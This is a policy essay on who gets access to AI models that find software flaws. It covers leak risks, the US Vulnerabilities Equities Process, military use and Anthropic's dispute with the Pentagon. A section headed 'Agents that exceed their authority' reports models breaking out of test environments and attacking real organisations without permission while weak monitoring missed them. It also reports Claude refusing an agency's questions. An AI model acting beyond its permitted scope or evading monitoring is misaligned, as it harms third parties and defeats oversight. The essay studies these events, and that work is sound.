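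Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes hacking tools for the United States and its close allies. In October 2025 its general manager, Peter Williams, pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components and selling them to a Russian broker that openly sells to the Russian government. He did this over about three years, in return for promises of millions of dollars in cryptocurrency. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison. Identity checks would not have stopped Williams, because he was who he said he was and had a legitimate reason to see the tools. Splitting up the material and recording every copy might have stopped him sooner, though a general manager could more easily get around both measures than most employees.

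AI models add to this risk because they find so many flaws. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs with Mythos Preview, 400 of them high or critical in severity, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. Until such flaws are fixed, someone has to keep a list of them with enough detail for engineers to reproduce each one.

That list of flaws may be worth more to a thief than an account. With an account, he still has to choose a target, pay for the model's time, sort real flaws from false ones, and avoid being noticed. The list gives him the results of work somebody else has already done, often including a working exploit. He can read it offline, and the developer can't cut off his access to it. It can also cover code that he could never have searched himself, such as a company's private software.

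Mozilla disclosed a leak of this kind in 2015, long before Mythos. Someone had used a privileged user's stolen password to read its restricted bug reports. The intruder saw 53 severe flaws, 10 of which had no released fix at the time, and Mozilla believed the intruder had used one of them to attack Firefox users.

The same reasoning applies more strongly to the weaknesses Mythos found in secure government systems, which Reuters reported in *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). A foreign intelligence service would value those results even without working exploits, because its own experts could write them.

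Unlike an account, a stolen list of flaws becomes less useful as the flaws are fixed. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the 53 flaws when the intruder read about them. But Mosk's study of disclosures found that Glasswing members, before they had early access, fixed only 28% of one programme's reports within 90 days. At that rate, 288 of the flaws on a stolen list of 400 serious ones would still be unfixed after three months.

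Even a fix reveals information about the flaw it repairs. The vendor has to change the flawed code, so anyone with the old and new versions can compare them and see where to look. From the changed lines, a skilled attacker can often work out the flaw and attack people still running the old version. In open-source projects, the change may be public before the repaired version reaches most users. This work used to take an expert, but the new models are best at reading code and guessing how it might fail, so the work probably takes less skill every year.

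Vendors can slow attackers down by delaying the release of technical details or by mixing the fix with other changes, but both measures also make it harder for a hospital's technicians to tell which update is urgent. Automatic updates help more because they shorten the time in which attackers can exploit what they learn from comparing the old and new versions of the software. For flaws that have no fix yet, the best control is to keep fewer copies of the findings. A developer can send each vendor only the flaws in its own products and delete the details once the vendor has fixed them.

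Cooperation between defenders can make it harder to contain exploits. Glasswing members agreed to share what they learned, and the American clearinghouse is supposed to stop organisations from searching the same software twice. If the clearinghouse collects working exploits from every participant, it will be a prime target for thieves. It could prevent much of the duplication by recording only who is searching which software, and leave the exploits with the vendors.

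### Agents that exceed their authority

An agent can also carry restricted capability outside its tier without anyone stealing it. After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet through a partner's test environment and broken into the systems of three organisations. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which the review had missed. In late July, AISI deliberately gave models internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs they acted against real targets without permission. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

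Everyone who started these runs had permission to use the models, so better identity checks would have made no difference. The controls that matter are isolation and monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes its July cases to a misconfigured test environment, and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes planned changes to containment and monitoring, new rules for outside testers, and the transfer of 150 engineers to security work. Monitoring had been weak. In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic's monitor sampled only 0.2% of the kind of traffic involved. If it sampled requests at random, an agent that made 100 requests would have had about an 82% chance of having none of them checked.

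### What each extra member adds

David Lindner, security chief at the software company Contrast Security, thought the April leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the member companies probably had access. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez that each addition to the group made a leak more likely. The April leak came through a contractor, but he is right that the risk grows with the size of the group, and a simple calculation shows how quickly.

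Suppose that each organisation has a 1% chance of a leak in a year, and that one organisation's luck has no effect on another's. The chance that a given organisation gets through the year is 0.99, and the chance that all *n* of them do is 0.99 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Nobody has measured the true rate, so the table also shows a lower and a higher one:

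| Yearly chance of a leak at each organisation | 12 organisations | 50 organisations | 200 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 11% | 39% | 87% |
| 3% | 31% | 78% | Over 99% |

If each organisation had a 1% chance of causing a leak, Glasswing's growth from 12 launch partners to about 200 organisations would make a leak likely rather than unlikely. But the security of each organisation matters as much as the number of organisations. Two hundred very careful organisations, at 0.1% each, are less likely to have a leak than 50 ordinary ones at 1%. Limiting the number of users lowers each organisation's risk. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, the chance is about 10% for an organisation with 100 users and about 2.5% for one with 25.

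A year may also be too long a period to consider. If attackers will have a comparable open-weight model in four months anyway, leaks in the first four months matter most. At the 1% yearly rate, the chance of at least one leak in that time is 4% for 12 organisations, 15% for 50 and 49% for 200. I think the risk is tolerable for a group of 50 if the members use the time well.

A compromise in one place can contribute to a leak in another, as the Mythos case shows, so it is wrong to assume that leaks are independent. Attackers first slipped malicious code into LiteLLM, an open-source package that Ee and Kraprayoon say underlies many AI agent systems. Another group used that compromise to get into Mercor, according to Tom's Hardware, and the data stolen from Mercor helped outsiders guess where Mythos Preview was. Members of an access programme also share contractors, login services and a few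 large cloud providers, so a single failure could expose many of them together.

Shared weaknesses make leaks rarer but much larger. Take an extreme case in which 50 organisations can leak only through one contractor, which has a 1% chance of failing. The chance of any leak is then 1%, rather than the 39% it would be if each organisation had an independent 1% chance, but when a leak happens, all 50 leak at once. The calculation so far also leaves out the developer and its vendors, who can leak the model however few organisations have access. If they have a 5% chance of doing so, the total chance of a leak rises from 11% to 16% for 12 organisations, but stays at about 87% for 200. A developer that gives access to very few organisations should therefore worry about its own vendors first.

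The percentages also give every leak equal weight, though some do far more harm than others. Developers can cut off access quickly. Anthropic closed the contractors' route the day it learned of it, and in June it switched off Mythos 5 for everybody within hours of a government order. Stolen findings lose value as people install the fixes, though many WannaCry victims hadn't installed a fix that had been available for almost two months. Stolen weights keep working for as long as somebody has a computer to run them on. The theft does less additional harm once an equally capable open-weight model is available, but until then the thief has the full capability and the developer can't interfere.

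### Which arrangement leaks what

A small group, broad verified access and a state-run testing service are each exposed in different places:

| What leaks | Small group | Broad verified access | State-run service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | Few to steal, but each is powerful | Many to steal, most with stricter safeguards | Few, because clients see only results |
| Answers | Copying needs a dishonest member or stolen sessions | Copying is easiest to hide among many users | Outsiders have little to copy |
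| Weights | Held by the developer and its cloud providers | Held by the same companies, perhaps on more servers | Possibly a further copy in government hands |
| Findings | Flaws in software that millions use | Many shorter lists, often poorly guarded | One list of many organisations' weaknesses |
| Agents' actions | Fewer runs, mostly by expert staff | Most runs, with the least supervision | Runs against clients' live systems |

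Broad access makes stolen accounts and copying more likely, and these are the leaks that a developer has the best chance of limiting. The developer can close accounts and keep the most dangerous abilities out of the lower tiers, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Blue. A small group has fewer such leaks, but a thief who breaks into one member's systems may find unfixed flaws in a widely used operating system.

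A state-run service looks safest if one counts accounts. Its weakness is that it gathers the findings in one place and relies on vetted insiders to protect them. The Shadow Brokers' tools came from an intelligence agency, and Williams ran a company that supplied one government and its allies, so strict vetting and secrecy had failed in both places. Either case might have been worse if the stolen material had included a current list of flaws in hundreds of organisations' networks. (Governments also keep some flaws secret on purpose, which gives a thief more to take.)

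The risk of a model's weights being stolen depends more on how many places store a copy than on how many members an access programme has. The roughly 150 organisations that Anthropic added to Glasswing in June hold no copy. A government that stores a model on its own servers for a 30-day review creates another place it could be stolen from, even if few officials can log in.

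## Whether military access can stay defensive

Suppose a military team obtains a restricted model for defence and uses it to search its own networks. The model finds a serious flaw in a remote-access product that thousands of companies and several foreign armies also use. The team can report the flaw to the product's maker, protect its own machines and say nothing, or save the flaw to use in an attack.

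Reporting a flaw helps everyone who installs the fix, but the military loses a way into those foreign networks. Reporting can also hurt people who are slow to install the fix. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), citing research by Google, describes a flaw that an AI research agent found in BeyondTrust's remote-support software in 2026. One group of attackers was using the flaw within four days of its publication, and five more groups were using it within seven.

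A military team that finds a flaw can quickly protect the military's own machines by switching off the affected feature or blocking the traffic that triggers the flaw. If it does only that, hospitals, power companies and the military's suppliers stay exposed without knowing it. This option is easy to overlook because nobody has to decide to attack anyone, but it leaves the team free to use the flaw in an attack later.

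Keeping the flaw gives the military a way in for as long as nobody else finds or steals it. If someone steals it, as happened with the NSA's EternalBlue, or a rival finds it independently, everyone who runs the product is exposed to attack. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation estimated in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws within a year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using different data in *Taking Stock* (2017), put the yearly rate at 15 to 20%. At those rates, outsiders would find about 6 to 20 of every 100 flaws an agency kept for a year.

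Both estimates were made before AI models could search code well, so the rate is probably higher now. The security company Forescout used commercial models and an open-source harness to find four zero-days in OpenNDS, a widely deployed network program, including one in code its own analysts had already checked by hand, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. If commercial models can do that, a flaw that only one military knows about will probably stay secret for less time than before.

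### How American agencies are supposed to choose

American agencies are supposed to make this choice together, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the agencies' competing interests in a flaw. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) is the charter for the process, which applies when the government learns of a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known.

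The agency that knows of the flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or restrict it. The NSA, which runs the secretariat, notifies the other agencies within one business day, and they have five business days to agree or object. If their experts can't agree, the case goes to the Equities Review Board, which normally meets once a month and can decide by majority vote. An agency that still disagrees can appeal to the National Security Council.

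Ten departments and agencies sit on the board. They include the CIA and the Defense Department, which brings the NSA and Cyber Command. Homeland Security, Treasury, Energy and Commerce are also members, and they have more to do with the companies that an unrepaired flaw would harm. The other four members are State, Justice, the budget office and the office of the director of national intelligence.

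On the defensive side, the board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do, and whether users would install a fix. On the operational side, it considers how useful the flaw is for intelligence, military or police work and whether another method would do. It also considers the harm to relations with industry and with foreign governments if people learned that the US government had known about the flaw.

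The default is to disclose a flaw "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using it for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security purposes. If the board decides to keep a flaw secret, it must reconsider that decision within a year.

The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) records Rob Joyce's defense of keeping some flaws for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". Joyce was the White House's cybersecurity coordinator when the charter came out and had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit. These agencies lose capabilities when they disclose flaws. An official quoted in FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) said the government had "given up some really exquisite capabilities".

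Nothing in this depends on how the government found the flaw. If an NSA analyst finds one with Mythos, the government knows about it, and the charter should apply just as it would if she had found it by reading the code herself. But there are several ways around it:

- The charter exempts flaws covered by "partner agreements and sensitive operations". The agency that holds such a flaw catalogues it internally and reports it to the board's chair, while the other members learn only how many there are. The details are in a classified annex. A contract with an AI developer could perhaps count as a partner agreement.
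- A badly configured device doesn't count as a vulnerability under the charter. Many of the weaknesses that a model finds in a particular network will be of this kind.
- The government may never learn the details. In 2016 the FBI paid a contractor to unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone and then said it couldn't submit the method for review, because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. A contractor that runs a model and sells only the resulting access could put an agency in the same position.

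The VEP is also an executive branch policy, so a president can change it without asking Congress. It binds only American agencies, and Britain's intelligence services also have access to Mythos Preview through AISI, according to The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos*. Britain has its own equities process, which also starts from a presumption of disclosure, but the American board has no say in it.

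### Whether a monthly board can keep up

In its first public count, the American government said it had disclosed 39 flaws through the VEP in 2023, including 10 that it had reviewed in earlier years and kept secret. It didn't say how many it was still keeping secret. Cloudflare alone found ten times as many serious flaws with Mythos Preview.

Suppose the board met for eight hours every month and spent half an hour on each flaw. It would review 16 a month, so a batch of 400 would take 25 months. If the agencies agreed on 90% of the flaws without a meeting, only 40 would reach the board, and it would finish in two and a half months. The process can therefore handle a large batch if agencies report nearly all the flaws straight to the maker and dispute very few.

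Military access could probably stay defensive, because most flaws are of little use to attackers. Google's researchers found that publicly disclosed vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, and that attackers had used about one in 431 of those disclosed during the year. However, half of the flaws that AI had probably found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. Google thinks this is largely because researchers point AI at sensitive software. A military team would do the same, so more of its finds would be useful for attack than the average suggests.

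Jason Healey and Michael Daniel argue in *After the Flood* (2026) that the coming flood of flaws requires changes to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Daniel helped to run the VEP as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. Rapid7, a security vendor, has also called for updates to the process, along with more money for the public catalogues of vulnerabilities.

The large number of flaws that AI models find also affects whether the government should usually disclose a flaw or keep it secret. If comparable models spread within months, others are more likely to find a flaw that the government keeps, which strengthens the case for disclosure. The government also loses less by disclosing a flaw if a model can find another way into the same target next week. But disclosure does less good when makers can't repair flaws as fast as they are reported. Federal News Network's *The AI arms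 race everyone’s ignoring* (2026), a commentary by a company that sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, claimed in June that makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos had found. Sending another report to a maker with a long backlog may protect nobody this year, but that is more a reason to tell makers which flaws to repair first than a reason to withhold the report.

The charter's rule that the board review a kept flaw once a year looks clearly out of date, because AISI estimates that open-weight models catch up with the best models in 4 to 7 months. If only the best model could find a flaw in January, anyone with a rented server may be able to find it by August, but the board might not review it again until the following January.

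### One officer for two organisations

The same general heads the NSA, which gathers intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and Cyber Command, which attacks foreign networks and defends the military's own. The arrangement dates from 2010. MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* reports that it was supposed to be temporary, letting the new command borrow the NSA's staff and equipment while it grew. The Senate confirmed Joshua Rudd to both posts by 71 votes to 29 in March 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd Confirmed as USCYBERCOM, NSA Leader*.

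Rudd told senators that the structure was "a very effective construct" because it gives one commander control over both intelligence and operations, though he promised to keep reviewing it. His argument has merit, since the analysts who watch a foreign network are often the people who know how to get into it, and two leaders might interfere with each other's work there. Congress has barred a split until Cyber Command has its own systems and tools.

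For access to AI models, though, the arrangement gives one person several roles. Rudd's agency uses these models, judges which ones the government may have early, and runs the VEP secretariat, which circulates cases to the board. His command is also one of the main users of any flaw the board decides to keep secret. He doesn't control the board's votes, but he has a strong interest in it keeping flaws secret.

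A reorganisation may shift the NSA further towards offence. Matishak (2026), in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'*, reported in September that Rudd was replacing the agency's directorates with centres for China, cybersecurity, AI, combat support and global intelligence. The aim was to get intelligence to battlefields faster. The agency's elite hacking unit was expected to join the global intelligence centre. Matishak's sources didn't know what would happen to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies on defence and would be well placed to tell them what a model finds.

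Appointing separate heads for the NSA and Cyber Command would help less than it might seem, because the NSA was responsible for both spying and defense long before Cyber Command existed. An independent NSA director would still have to choose between fixing flaws in a foreign government's software and using them to spy on it.

### What armed forces have done with the models

Military plans for these models are fairly public. In his cyber strategy of 6 March, President Trump promises to adopt AI agents that "securely scale network defense and disruption". Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* interprets this phrase as covering attack as well as defence. In September, officials previewed a Pentagon cyber strategy that emphasises offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026).

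Much less is public about how the military has actually used these models. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that it had used Claude, through Palantir, in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but what the model did there is unclear. Just Security mentions cyber operations that supported American military action in Venezuela and Iran, but doesn't name any model used in the hacking. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos Preview to search Microsoft's products for flaws, which could be the first step in either a repair or an attack.

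None of these accounts describes American or allied forces using Mythos or one of OpenAI's cyber models to break into a foreign network. The best-documented state campaign with a leading model is still China's 2025 espionage campaign, which used a model anyone could buy.

Some armed forces are probably at least trying out these models for attack. They have the motive and, in some cases, the access, and their published strategies suggest it. Because they would keep such work secret, the lack of reports is only weak evidence against it. But this is an inference, and it doesn't show whether the models have made any difference.

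### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic went to court over whether a developer may set any limits on how a military customer uses its model. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the history from a court opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept it, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

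On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a product from its systems and its contractors' work for it. Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, a deadline that passed on 2 September.

Hegseth relied on two laws, and courts have upheld his decision under only one. In August a federal judge in California held that the department had acted unlawfully under a military procurement law, which she read as requiring some hostile intent by the supplier. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", but ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply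 Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the risk under this law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

According to the court, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and the Department of War feared that it might add more and stop the model from doing something the department considered authorised. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) lists the evidence. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would break its terms. Officials worried that people could die if the model refused during a live operation. That worry is serious, but it seems a better reason to choose another supplier than to bar contractors from using Claude.

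On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he did not give the notice and chance to respond that Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). The request was still pending two days later. Morse thought the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

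The dispute matters to any developer that wants to keep its model defensive, even though neither of Anthropic's two prohibitions concerns hacking. A developer that trained its model to refuse attacks on foreign networks, and held a military customer to that limit, would be doing the kind of thing the appeals court accepted as a reason for exclusion.

Other developers accepted more permissive terms. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military use in January 2024 but still forbade customers to use its services to develop weapons, injure people or destroy property, Babel's *OpenAI співпрацює з Пентагоном у сфері кібербезпеки* reported at the time. Hours after Anthropic's deadline passed, OpenAI announced an agreement that let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It stated its own limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, tied them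 largely to existing law, and kept the models in its own cloud with its own safeguards. In early March its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use its services without a further change to the contract. Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems a few days before OpenAI's agreement.

American law allows the military to attack foreign networks with the right authorisation. A contract that allows all lawful uses therefore permits such attacks unless another clause forbids them. The Daybreak rules seem to forbid them, since members may test only systems they own or have permission to test. It isn't clear from the published terms whether the contract or the Daybreak rules would prevail if a military customer were subject to both.

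### Practising attack at Crossed Swords

Crossed Swords is an annual exercise run by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence in Tallinn. It began as training for red teams, who play the attackers in a larger exercise, Locked Shields. *UGVs join Crossed Swords cyber exercise* (Cowan, 2019) described it as red-team training when it had just over 100 participants. According to *Exercise Crossed Swords*, slides by the exercise's directors, Dall and Hladky, by 2025 it had about 240 participants, two cyber headquarters, legal advisers and special operations forces, and it covered planning and carrying out both offensive and defensive operations.

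In November 2026 the exercise added a training stream in which participants built, deployed and evaluated AI agents "for cyber operations". Daybreak was part of the technical environment. OpenAI says the agents worked alongside people as operators and that the training emphasised human oversight. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* quotes Sasha Baker of OpenAI as saying that Daybreak was helping NATO's defenders to "find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers can exploit them".

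The public descriptions don't show whether the agents attacked anything, but some probably did, given the purpose of the exercise. If they attacked only the organisers' practice networks, they broke no rule, because the owners had agreed. Defenders ordinarily train this way. American and allied forces did much the same at Cyber Flag in July. According to U.S. Cyber Command, they used real offensive and defensive tools on fictional networks, and the organisers used more AI than before.

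OpenAI can control what happens on its own service during the exercise, but participants who have built an agent that can take over a practice network leave knowing most of what they need to build one for a real network. They can take home their instructions, their tools and their sense of where the agent fails, but not the model. Whether they can rebuild the agent therefore depends largely on which models their country's forces can use afterwards. An army with its own contract for all lawful uses of a model could do it within days.

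### Whether defence justifies keeping flaws

Supporters of military access would say that it should include offensive use. A team that has never broken into a network is bad at spotting intruders. Some attacks also protect people directly, for example when a military shuts down the servers that a criminal gang uses for ransomware. Deterrence needs offensive means too, because a state that can't hit back may invite attacks.

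The argument from practice is a good one, but it doesn't justify keeping secret a flaw in a product that hospitals use. A red team needs targets and techniques, and it can practise with old flaws or ones planted for the purpose.

Deterrence is a weaker reason to keep any particular flaw secret. A flaw can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it, and an enemy that learns which flaw it is will repair it. Deterrence comes from a general reputation for being able to get in, which the United States had before Mythos. Attackers also do a great deal with known flaws. Google's researchers think most of the growth in exploitation in 2026 came from flaws that were already public. A military that reported every flaw it found with one restricted model could still use stolen passwords, unpatched machines and whatever it found by other means. It would lose some ability to attack the best-defended targets,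 where a new flaw may be the only way in.

The opposing view is that a military admitted to an access tier for defence should have to disclose the flaws it finds there, mostly out of fairness to everyone else. Developers keep these models from independent researchers and small companies on the understanding that members will repair software for all of them. A member that keeps flaws secret benefits from the restriction while those excluded bear the risk. This argument seems right for flaws in widely used products. It is less convincing for, say, a flaw in a Russian missile-guidance program that no civilian runs, and a sensible disclosure duty would exempt such flaws.

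A duty of this kind would not limit a military to defence, because the same force could attack with another model under another contract. It would only ensure that access granted for defence leads to repaired software, which is a more modest aim and easier to check.

### What could enforce the line

The easiest measure is to give defensive and offensive units separate accounts. The defensive team's account would reach only its own networks and code, and any offensive unit would need a different account under a different contract. This makes it clear which terms apply to a given search. But it can't stop an analyst from telling a colleague in an offensive unit what the model found, which would be easy at Fort Meade, where the NSA and Cyber Command share a campus and staff.

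Logs that a third party can read would catch more. The log of a search shows what the model found and when, so an auditor could compare it with the list of flaws the team reported. A military won't let the model's developer read about its classified networks, and the developer may see nothing if the model runs on the military's own servers. An inspector general, or a small office with security clearances that answers to Congress, would be more acceptable to the military. But the logs would also give thieves another list of unfixed flaws to steal.

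Hashes, which Anthropic used to prove what Mythos had found, could partly solve this problem. The software around the model could compute a hash of each confirmed flaw as soon as the model reports it and send only the hash to the auditor, who would then hold no usable list of flaws. After 90 days, the team would have to show either that it gave the maker of the flawed software a report matching the hash or that somebody with authority granted an exception. The scheme would fail if the team could switch the recording off, or describe a flaw so vaguely that the model never confirmed it.

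A duty to disclose vulnerabilities by default would do the most to keep military access defensive, because anyone who wanted to keep one secret would have to act. At present an agency can delay disclosure simply because a board is busy. Under a default with a deadline, the software's maker would get the report unless someone obtained an exception in time, so a backlog would favour disclosure. SecPod's *What Happens After Mythos Finds a Vulnerability* describes Anthropic already handling its own finds in roughly this way. Exceptions should be granted by a body outside the military and last perhaps three months, which is shorter than the lead of the best closed models. For attacks, Just Security recommends a similar check, with executive-level sign-off and a written risk assessment before a highly autonomous agent carries out a high-risk operation.

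All of this needs a penalty, and a developer is badly placed to impose one. Its main sanction is to close the account. Doing that to the Pentagon would risk the label that Anthropic got and the loss of every contractor's business, and a competitor with looser terms would take over the work. Congress could write the duty into law for any agency that accepts a restricted model, so that it applied whichever developer the agency chose. A bipartisan bill to put the VEP itself into law failed in 2017, when a board that met monthly could still keep up with the flaws.

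## Who chooses the members, and on what terms

A disclosure requirement from Congress would not settle who chooses the members. Anthropic chose the first Glasswing group itself. OpenAI also runs its own programme, but its employee Sasha Baker said in April that the company should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools", as Gold (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*. OpenAI has an interest in sharing the choice, because others would then share the blame if a member misused a model.

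### Six decisions

An access programme involves at least six decisions: who qualifies, who vets the applicants, who sees the logs of what members do, who can suspend a member, who pays, and where the findings go. One organisation can make all six, or several can divide them up.

Developers are poorly placed to decide alone who qualifies, as four employees of the cable company Comcast argue in a paper for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute. They point out that communications networks, power systems, industrial controls and banks run on different software, and that no single company can see all of it. A developer that picks members case by case may therefore leave out a whole sector without noticing. The argument holds even though Comcast was not among Glasswing's launch partners and would gain from rules that favoured network operators.

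Vetting is more routine, and a developer can do much of it. But Kale (2026) warns in *The waitlist is not the control* that a vendor's decision to admit a company doesn't show that the company is ready to use the model. A national cyber agency may also know better than a developer in San Francisco whether a small foreign water company is genuine.

The logs should have a second reader, because both developers and victims can miss break-ins. *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) says developers' monitoring was so poor that they discovered most of the year's break-ins by their own models only long afterwards. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) says two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into during Anthropic's tests had not noticed. But a member's logs may describe security flaws it has not fixed, so an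 outside auditor should probably read them where the member keeps them, and only when there is a reason to.

Suspension has to be fast because a stolen account can do damage within hours. But a wrongly suspended member may be responding to an attack, and needs a quick appeal to someone other than whoever ordered the suspension. In August, even developers had no settled route of appeal under the American government's classified review, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

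Cost affects who can take part. *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an IAPS memo by Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, says Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Work that costs a county $1,000 a month with a smaller model would cost about $25,000 with Mythos. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* says its $1 billion commitment covers training and technical support as well as subsidised access. That is more useful to a short-staffed hospital than credits alone, but OpenAI still decides who gets this help.

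CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* recommends that general-purpose patches be open source. Anyone running the same code, including non-members, could then use them.

The table compares three ways to allocate these decisions. The first is close to Glasswing in April. The second resembles the arrangement in late June, when the commerce secretary's list determined who could use Mythos 5. The third resembles the plan for CISA to scan other agencies' networks, or Scheme D, in which the operator keeps the model and shares only results.

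| Decision | Developer runs it | Developer runs it, government has a veto | Public body operates the model for others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Developer sets the criteria | Developer proposes members and officials can refuse them | Law or the public body sets priorities |
| Who vets | Developer | Developer and officials | Public body checks its own staff and each client's permission |
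| Who sees the logs | Developer, within its privacy terms | Developer, with officials told of serious misuse | Public body and its auditors |
| Who can suspend | Developer | Either one | Public body can drop a client, and the developer may be able to cut off the public body |
| Who pays | Members, with credits from the developer | Members and the developer, while taxpayers fund the review | Mostly taxpayers |
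| Where findings go | Member decides, within the terms | Member decides, perhaps with a duty to inform officials | Client and software maker, unless the body may keep some |

A developer that chooses the members can start quickly, but it has a strong incentive to favour good customers. A government veto guards against dangerous members but does little about favouritism, because officials can't use it to add a water utility that the developer overlooked. The veto also makes refusals harder to contest, since an applicant may not know whether the developer or the government turned it down.

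A public body could serve organisations that no developer would pick, and it can answer to a legislature. But it would need enough staff, and CISA had already lost many of its own. Giving CISA this job without more money would probably create a long queue.

### What goes wrong when developers vet separately

Suppose five developers each run an access programme that turns away 90% of fraudulent applicants. A fraudster refused by one can apply to the next. If the five decisions are independent, a fraudster who is willing to try all five has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting into at least one, compared with 10% if there were only one programme.

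The obvious remedy is a shared decision, which would bring the figure back down to one in ten. But it would also spread mistakes. If each developer wrongly refuses 5% of honest applicants, almost nobody honest fails with all five. Under a single shared decision, 50 of every 1,000 honest applicants would lose access to every leading model at once. (A well-made front company might fool all five developers in the same way, in which case sharing the decision would gain less than these figures suggest.)

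A better compromise is for developers to share evidence but make their own decisions about members. A developer that catches an applicant with forged documents, or a member attacking systems without permission, would tell the other developers, but it would not tell them about ordinary refusals. The accused could see the evidence and reply.

Having each company monitor only its own models has a similar weakness. An attacker could use one company's model to study a target's network and another's to write an exploit for a product running on that network. Each company would see only work that a professional tester might do. Anthropic caught some attackers only by looking at many requests together, and nobody can do that across companies that don't share information.

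When Hugging Face was broken into, the company could not tell at first whose model had attacked it. A simpler use for cooperation would be a common channel for victims to send developers the technical traces of an attack, so that each developer could search its own records the same day.

The developers already have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, where they could agree on such a channel and on common definitions of the tiers. Its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reflects some agreement on principles, including that companies must weigh the benefits to defenders as well as the risks. But the Forum is the developers' own organisation, so it would be a poor place to hear an appeal against one of them. It also can't stop an applicant whom every developer has refused from downloading an open-weight model.

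### Proposals for sharing the decisions

IAPS came to favor a larger government role as the models improved. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, the earlier of its two memos, left developers to choose which defenders would get access. The government would supply standard tests of cyber capability, pay for research, publish technical guidance, offer developers incentives to help important defenders, and help state and local governments adopt the tools.

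After Glasswing, Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt wanted the White House to lead. One reason they gave was that developers can't know certain things, such as classified intelligence about attackers and which systems federal missions depend on. They also pointed to software written for the government's own use, which no Glasswing member is responsible for and only the government can repair.

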